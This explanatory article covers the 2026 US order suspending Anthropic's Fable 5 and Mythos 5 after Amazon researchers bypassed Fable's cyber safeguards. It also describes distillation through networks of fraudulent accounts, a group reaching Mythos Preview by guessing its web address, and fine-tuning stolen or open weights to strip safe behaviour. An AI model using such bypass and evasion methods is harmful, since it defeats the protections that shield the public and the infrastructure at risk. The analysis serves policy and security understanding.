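# The fear that a jailbroken or stolen frontier AI model would give a rival state decisive power, and the access restrictions it drives

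## What counts as access to a frontier model, and how a rival could get it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them. The US government fears that Chinese companies or security services will use American models, imitate them or steal them, and gain an edge in hacking, weapons research or AI development. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that Chinese AI with the hacking skills of the best American models would make intrusions by groups such as Volt Typhoon, which has already gained footholds in US critical infrastructure, faster and harder to detect. The Chinese government fears losing China's own technology, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on that technology. "Access" can mean anything from typing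 questions into a website to holding a complete copy of a model on one's own machines, and the danger depends a good deal on which kind a rival has.

### Weights, the API and safeguards

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers over enormous datasets, and the finished weights hold what the model has learned. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. Running a model costs far less than training it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4, against an estimated half a cent or less to process a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model. Those figures are dated, and CNAS puts a current training run in the hundreds of millions of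 dollars, but the large gap between the two costs remains and is the reason weights are worth stealing.

Most users never have access to a model's weights. The company keeps them on its own servers or a cloud partner's and offers the model through an application programming interface (API). With API access, the user's software sends a request over the internet, the model runs on the provider's chips, and only the answer comes back. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Models released this way are called open-weight models.

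A provider that keeps the weights can monitor requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and withdraw the model, but it doesn't always see every request. When a customer uses Claude, the American company Anthropic's model family, through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and CNAS notes that Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Anthropic now requires all traffic to its strongest models to be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

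Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the ones Anthropic uses. The company trains the model to decline some requests and runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block the ones that look harmful. It also reviews past use for patterns of misuse. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, a buffer it calls a safety margin. Only the trained reluctance is part of the model's weights. The classifiers and monitoring run separately, on machines the provider controls.

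On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched one model as two products with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. More than 95% of sessions in Anthropic's early data involved no switch. The classifiers kept Fable from making any progress in Anthropic's hacking tests, though these did not include attempts to evade the classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, and at launch Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division in the November update. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations working in cybersecurity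 or biomedicine must apply and pass a verification programme to use Mythos.

Fable, the public version, and Mythos, the version for vetted specialists, share the same weights and differ mainly in the safeguards around the model. Someone who got past all of Fable's cyber safeguards would have roughly the hacking abilities of Mythos. Someone who copied the shared weights presumably would too.

### Three routes for a rival

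A rival state, or a company working for it, can use a frontier model over the internet under a false identity or with the help of a jailbreak. It can also train its own model on the answers, or steal the frontier model's weights.

| Route | What the rival holds afterwards | Can the provider take it back? | What the rival still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through a disguised account or a jailbreak | The answers, and use of the model while access lasts | The access, yes; the answers, no | The weights, secrecy from the provider, any assurance of access tomorrow |
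| Distillation | A model of its own with some of the original's abilities | No, though the provider can try to cut off further answers | The rest of the original's abilities; it must find its own chips and staff for training |
| Theft of the weights | A full copy of one version | No | Later versions, most of the know-how for building them, and perhaps the chips to run many copies |

**Use.** A Chinese user of an American model may first have to get an account. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers who get around this by running networks of fraudulent accounts across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. They mix their customers' traffic to make it harder to trace, and they replace accounts that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts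 at once.

A disguised account by itself gives the rival only what any paying customer gets, which in Fable's case excludes most help with hacking or biology. That access is still useful for work that doesn't require getting past a safeguard. For example, a US government advisory of September 2026 alleges that the Chinese company MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own internal software work.

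A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Jailbreaks differ in what they unlock. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin and release behaviour very unlikely to do harm, from narrow harmful ones, which release one specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak releases a whole class of dangerous behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to all jailbreaks. It says it aims to make the serious ones take so much time and effort to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

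A provider can cut off much of the access a jailbreak gives once it learns of the technique. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. But the provider can't take back answers the model has already given. If a model has told a rival's hackers about a flaw in a power grid's control software, they may be able to exploit it until somebody repairs it.

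This is also the only route on which the rival needs hardly any chips of its own, because the model runs on the provider's chips, and the rival gets new versions as soon as they go on sale. But every request passes through an American company's servers, and the company may keep it on file for a month, so an intelligence service that used the model to plan an operation would risk exposing its plans.

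**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers do the same. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

The developer sends the stronger model many prompts aimed at a particular skill, such as programming, and collects the answers as training material. According to CNAS, the stronger model can also write out its reasoning step by step for the weaker one to imitate, remove errors from a dataset, or grade the weaker model's attempts at hard problems so that further training can reward the good ones. None of this requires access to the weights, so the security companies have built around them doesn't prevent it. The prompts generally don't have to be dangerous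 either. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which looks innocent on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In the September advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said that it significantly reduced development time and cost. They also reported that Moonshot had drawn significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. If so, Fable's classifiers against distillation did not prevent this.

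Distillation gives the rival a model with its own weights, which the American provider cannot shut off. Anthropic warns that the safeguards are unlikely to be copied along with the abilities, and if the rival publishes the weights, other developers can use them too. But the result is only a partial imitation, and making it requires a capable base model, engineers who know what to ask for, and chips. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale itself takes advanced chips, and CNAS says China has a large and growing deficit in computing power. The rival also has to go back for more when the American model improves. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

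It is harder to establish how much ability a rival gains through distillation than to establish the volume of traffic. CNAS thinks the threat is serious enough to act on now, but concedes that measuring the gain directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and that outside analysts have neither the model nor the data.

**Theft.** A rival that steals the weights gets one whole model at once. RAND identified only two other things the thief needs, the computing power to run the model and its architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. Frontier weights run to terabytes, so a large unexplained transfer is easier to notice than the theft of an idea. Even so, RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable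 models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A thief who has a model's weights escapes nearly all the controls a developer has over API access. The best evidence comes from open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one is in much the same position as a thief. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that anyone who has a model can trivially switch off the filters that come with it and, with enough fine-tuning (further training on selected examples), undo whatever safe behaviour the developer trained into the weights. The provider cannot monitor or recall these copies. The paper contrasts two OpenAI releases. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and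 people were downloading them over three million times a month.

The other two routes give a rival only the models a company has chosen to offer, but an intruder in its network might steal a stronger one that only its staff use. In the informal post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee considers this one of the better reasons to steal a model, provided that the unreleased model speeds up AI research.

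Stolen weights give a thief one fixed model and reveal little about how to build the next version. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, distinguishes stolen weights from stolen know-how, such as a better training method. A thief can use the weights immediately, without any research. Know-how lets a thief build frontier models generation after generation, but only with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Banerjee remarks that an intruder good enough to take the weights may well take some of the know-how at the same time. Chips also limit the use of stolen weights, though how tightly depends on the purpose. Serving the public takes a vast number of chips, while a hacking unit would need far fewer.

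### Export controls and deemed exports

An export control is a rule requiring a government licence before a technology goes to certain foreign places or people. The main US export controls are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The familiar example is a crate of advanced chips, which has an address on it and crosses a border, where customs officers can stop it.

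The regulations also cover "technology" in the sense of information, which can be exported without leaving the country. BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country of nationality, known as a deemed export. For example, if model weights were controlled for China, giving a copy to a Chinese citizen on a work visa at a California laboratory would be an export to China, even if both stayed in the state. The rule exempts permanent residents and protected individuals such as refugees. It also requires a licence only if sending the technology to the person's home country would need one, so sharing it with a colleague of another nationality might not require one.

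These categories fit the three routes unevenly. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest match, but they never leave the provider's servers, so a control on them would miss ordinary API customers and apply to the company's own foreign staff. It is far from clear whether remote use of a model is an export at all. Under the University of Pittsburgh's compliance guidance for equipment, a foreign person in the United States may operate a controlled item without a licence, and may need one only to receive the technology or source code behind it. An API customer looks more like the operator, which suggests that remote use might not be an export. But the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for instance if they contained what someone needs to build a tool for cyberattacks. The government had never enforced export controls over access to an AI model before its June 2026 order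 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such an order binds the provider, which can then turn away customers it recognises as foreign, but it does not stop someone who steals the weights.

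## The June 2026 order that cut off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order of 12 June 2026 lasted 18 days. It came after Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. US officials believed that the bypass opened up the model's full hacking abilities and feared that foreign military intelligence services would use them. Anthropic believed that the bypass had exposed only abilities that weaker models already had. Much of the record comes from unnamed people on the two sides who spoke to reporters, and their accounts conflict on several points.

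### Why Anthropic had held Mythos back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, but decided not to release it publicly. *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic's reason was the model's unprecedented ability to quickly find and exploit software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. In tests, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. One of them, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (The Next Web, 2026).

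Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could fix flaws in their own systems before hackers found them. The programme began with 12 American technology and financial firms and soon added about 40 software companies. In the announcement, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely. It said it first had to develop safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs, which it planned to test on a less risky model.

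Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a small group, which gathers information about unreleased models in a private Discord channel, had bypassed the restriction and got into Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement. One member was a third-party contractor, according to Fortune (2026). The group had apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models, The Next Web reported. Bloomberg's source said the group kept using Mythos regularly, though not for hacking (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. The group needed neither a jailbreak nor the model's weights, and a foreign intelligence service could presumably try the same approach.

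US agencies were using Mythos themselves. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that it "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. A US official later gave the Associated Press a more limited account, which SecurityWeek published as *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. In that version, Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during an exercise run by intelligence agencies and Anthropic, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment. The official's version is safer to rely on, although it comes from a single unnamed person. Even the limited account would worry officials responsible for defending classified networks.

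By early June the administration was also unhappy about who else had Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relayed a Washington Post report that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 further organisations that were to receive the model, many of them overseas, and that the administration had approved it. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The government asked Anthropic to cut the company off, and Anthropic did. Officials had considered export controls then but held off once the company lost its access, according to a press account on Democratic Rep. Liccardo's website. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. If so, the Amazon finding strengthened the case for a measure that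 the NSA already wanted.

### The launch and the Amazon finding

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. In the preceding weeks, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, though the company thought someone probably would eventually.

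Much depended on those safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, that Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as writing exploits. Fable 5, which passes hacking requests to Opus 4.8, scored about the same as Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand. Axios reported in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* that officials did not object, according to a source close to the company. Another person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

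Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud. Its researchers were testing Fable that week, possibly because the government had asked the company for feedback, as one unnamed source told Politico. They asked the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws in it. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so a request for repairs can also produce a list of weaknesses. Fable found a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

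Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had obtained output useful for finding vulnerabilities, along with test scripts that somebody could turn into proof-of-concept code (*Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*, 2026). In her view, they had asked the questions that ordinary defenders ask. She told Axios that all AI models need to be able to help defenders in this way.

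Amazon promptly notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials that was meant to be about another subject. According to two sources whom Herrera and Nolan describe as familiar with Amazon, Jassy mentioned the finding, and the officials encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-assisted hacking could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to him the same day. He described the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

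### The order and the shutdown

The two sides give different accounts of how Friday 12 June began. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Washington time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

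Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke with senior officials that day. He defended the safeguards and argued that such a specific bypass did not carry the risk of a broader jailbreak, according to Politico reporting quoted in Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic*. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

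Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. in an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without making a general rule. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national inside the United States. Reuters saw a copy of the letter and reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), published by the Miami Herald, that Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

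Lutnick's order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available. The order also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. It was meant to keep Mythos 5 from foreign intelligence services, but Defense One (2026) reported that parts of the NSA also lost access. One of its sources thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

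Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns beforehand, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review.

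### Whether Anthropic refused to act

The administration's fullest public account came on 13 June from David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's panel of science advisers and formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks wrote on X that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak in the guardrails that separated the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had patched the flaw. Sacks added that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon was therefore hard to describe as anything but serious, according to the summary in Tom's Hardware,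 *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

Sacks, who did not claim to have been on the calls, presented his account as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government. Unnamed officials told much the same story. One accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), and said the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The same source said the first call included a request to take Fable down but no details about the flaw, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

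Both sides agree that the government asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and that Anthropic argued back. Fable stayed up until the letter came, and in its statement that night Anthropic made clear that it did not think a narrow bypass justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Sacks is therefore substantially right about withdrawal, but his claim that Anthropic refused a repair is weaker. The company could turn a model off within hours, as it did that evening, but the repair it eventually made was a newly trained classifier, announced on 30 June, which nobody could have built and tested within a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic could have offered to take Fable down while it worked on a repair. An unnamed person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that this would have avoided the order.

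Some observers suspected that an earlier dispute was behind the order. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the administration had then ordered federal agencies to stop using them and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks said it was wrong to tie the export controls to that dispute. On 19 June President Trump said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" after the order and that he did not consider it a national security threat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). His praise is hard to reconcile with his own officials' talk of recklessness, although they were complaining about the company's conduct in the hours before the order.

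### What the bypass exposed

Sacks's argument about a cyberweapon depends on whether the Amazon technique reached the abilities that set Mythos apart. Officials told Fox Business that it did, saying Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic said on 12 June that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

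On 30 June Anthropic published the results of its own comparison, in which it gave less capable models the same problems. Those that could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable included Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration of the single demonstrated exploit. The tested models also included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the smallest and cheapest model in the Claude family.

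Two models on that list especially weaken the government's case. Opus 4.8 answers when Fable's classifiers block a request, so a blocked user could have got the same results from the replacement. Kimi K2.7 is Chinese, so if Anthropic's tests are right, a Chinese intelligence service would have gained nothing from Amazon's finding that it could not already get from a domestic model.

The tests have limits. Anthropic ran them on its own product during a dispute, and its post leaves out the prompts and the number of attempts each model needed. The tests also covered only what the Amazon researchers obtained. An attacker with more time might have used the same technique on harder targets, where Fable's abilities would exceed those of the older models. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments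 of frontier models, but he described no results in the exchange that S&P Global reported.

Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Moussouris, who read the research report because Anthropic sent it to her, said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 100 security specialists signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the order. The letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good". Anthropic's own 30 June post rated Mythos 5 more highly, calling it better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. The company defends Fable on the narrower ground that the bypass never reached those abilities.

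Anthropic assessed the abilities that the jailbreak had released, while the officials seem to have been more concerned about those the safeguards still blocked. One official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, it matters little that GPT-5.5 could find the same bugs, because a further bypass of Fable might release Mythos's abilities, while one of GPT-5.5 would release only its own. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to any bypass, however trivial. Press accounts said officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could get past, and many AI security experts say that no known technique can provide these. A government that held every company to that standard would have to keep all models of this strength off the market.

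### How the models came back

By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. The talks reached an impasse on Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, but on 18 June Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal. The same day, four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick a letter, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis of his finding about military intelligence and the tests behind it, and asked whether other public models had the same capability. They requested answers by 26 June.

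On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, allowing the company to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Brown had met with Lutnick and other officials while Amodei stayed in the background. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's efforts had "yielded significant progress" but did not mention Fable, as The Next Web reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group* (2026). The more dangerous version came back first because Anthropic could control who received it.

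Four days later the government lifted the export controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might still give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure does not show how well the classifier would block other techniques.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this account is accurate, it is awkward for the Commerce Department, because when a congresswoman asked Kessler whether his bureau had done its own analysis before the order, he pointed to CAISI as the office responsible for such assessments. CAISI's testers may have thought the original safeguards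 were strong but still not strong enough for a model like this. Anthropic does not say when they tested the old version or whether they advised for or against the order.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July to users around the world, including the foreign users the order had been meant to exclude. By then Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations, and was still coordinating with the government over its other partners in the US and abroad. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint testing. It began working with other companies to draft a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It isn't clear how much the new classifier and these promises each contributed to the settlement.

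### Suspected Chinese access to Mythos

In the passages of Lutnick's letter that Reuters reported, he warned that military intelligence users in China could come to use the models, but he did not allege that any had. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a report for the news site Semafor, cited one person familiar with the matter, who said that the White House had acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group this was, how it had gained access, or how the White House had learned of it. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House did not raise Chinese access in the talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. The White House did not immediately respond to Semafor's request for comment.

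Other outlets sometimes stated the claim more firmly than was warranted. Fortune, for instance, wrote a day later that the suspected group had used the jailbreak Amazon discovered. Semafor's report does not link the group to that jailbreak, and a group that already had Mythos would not have needed a way around Fable's safeguards.

The Washington Post's story about the Korean telecommunications company may explain Semafor's report, and Gizmodo connected the two. WIRED then identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. If SK Telecom was the group Semafor's source meant, Anthropic had knowingly given it access, and its link to China consisted of alleged business ties. That would also explain how Anthropic could say that nobody had mentioned Chinese access in the talks over Fable, because the government had raised SK Telecom separately and Anthropic had already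 cut off the company's access.

SK Telecom's ties to China look modest, and the company denies having any. It earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. It also holds a stake worth roughly $17 million in a joint venture it formed in 2004 with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier. Its parent, SK Group, has much larger interests in China, including in semiconductors. Yet SK hynix, the group's chipmaker, received Mythos in the same expansion, and WIRED identified only SK Telecom as a company that Anthropic had to cut off.

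Later reporting in June neither confirmed nor refuted Semafor's account, and it contained no evidence that a Chinese organisation had used Mythos. When Kessler defended the order in July, he gave the risk of the model spreading as his reason. Anthropic kept working with SK Telecom. On 17 June, while both models were still offline, it signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry that listed the carrier among its local partners.

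## The case for keeping frontier models from a rival state

In June 2026, US officials justified restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the grounds that foreign military intelligence services might use them for hacking. Many people who want to keep frontier models from China have a much larger fear, that sufficiently advanced AI could let one country dominate all the others and that the theft of a model could decide which country it is. Both fears lead to the same recommendation, so people easily shift from one to the other. But the evidence for the hacking fear comes from existing models, and it does little to support the fear of domination.

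Supporters seldom spell out the whole argument. Put together from their writings, it has six premises:

1. The model can do something important that the rival cannot already do with its own models or other tools.
2. Safeguards or security will sometimes fail, so the rival will sometimes get in.
3. Access carries the ability over to the rival, at least in large part.
4. The rival can use the ability at scale before others repair their weaknesses or move further ahead.
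5. The resulting advantage is grave or, in the strong version, decisive.
6. Restriction prevents more harm than it causes.

Supporters' strongest claim is that protection will sometimes fail. Anthropic doubts that any model can be immune to every jailbreak. Model weights are also hard to protect. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argued that keeping them from foreign adversaries would take an unprecedented level of security. Harjas's *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July 2026 by taking over two employees' accounts. Taking over an account falls well short of copying the weights, but an intelligence service has far more resources than a startup.

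The case for restricting access assumes that the rival lacks the model's abilities, which can quickly stop being true. Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 by mid-July, and Zimmermann (2026) reported in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that it was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Using such abilities at scale also takes chips, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts American AI computing power at about nine times China's.

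### The modest claim: serious cyberattacks

The modest claim is that a hostile state with access to a model like Mythos could carry out serious cyberattacks that it otherwise could not. A state's hackers already have targets, staff and often a foothold in the networks they want to attack. A model that quickly finds unknown flaws would give them more ways in. Before Mythos existed, The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warned that stolen models could help Chinese hackers write malware that evades detection and strengthen the operations they were already running against US infrastructure.

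This claim doesn't depend on any forecast about future AI, and it holds even if the advantage is temporary. An intruder who gets into a power company's network in March may still be there after the company repairs the flaw in April. But defenders can use the same model to find the same flaws, so the danger is greatest between the model's appearance and the repairs. That supports giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, more strongly than it supports a permanent ban. The reasoning may not apply to biology. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because biological attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

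In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei argues that Mythos Preview showed that frontier models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He later makes a stronger claim, comparing AI with nuclear weapons, "but potentially even more so", if AI soon becomes something close to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects this within a year or two if models keep improving with computing power as they have so far. Mythos is good evidence for his warning about cyberattacks but much weaker evidence for the nuclear comparison, which depends on that forecast.

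### The strong claim: deciding the contest between states

The term for the strong claim, "decisive strategic advantage," comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He applied the term to any group, state or not, that built a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans.

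Whether such a group gains decisive power depends largely on how quickly it pulls ahead. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast jump in ability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. Short of rapid changes, he wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional". He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than to let the firm take theirs.

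Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He argued that a country with superintelligence could run billions of copies of it as scientists and engineers, day and night, and make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robot factories would then build the newly designed weapons in huge quantities.

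Aschenbrenner believes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the coalition in numbers, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

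Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would probably overcome nuclear deterrence too. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, whereas a country that has them can threaten to destroy an attacker even while losing a war. But better sensors could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage the weapons on the ground, and mass-produced interceptors could stop any missiles still launched. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow this down.

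Amodei reasons similarly. He imagines 100 million AI geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture, 10 million to weapons research and so on. A country without powerful AI, or even three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen fighting Second World War marines. He also fears that AI could make repression permanent, so he thinks it matters more that the most powerful countries are democracies.

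Aschenbrenner and Amodei usually describe leads of years, whereas analysts mostly put Chinese models several months behind American ones. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive", but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and build successors that do it faster. Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* similarly argued that a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI. He told ChinaTalk he wrote it because people had misread DeepSeek's cheap model, which he considered part of a long trend of falling costs.

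The intelligence explosion also explains why supporters of the strong claim worry so much about theft. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much without the know-how behind it. He worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself, just before an intelligence explosion begins. China could then put the copies to work at once, he argued, and even if it had been far behind, "any lead the US had would vanish". So he doesn't consider every frontier model decisive, and the one he most wants to protect might never go on sale.

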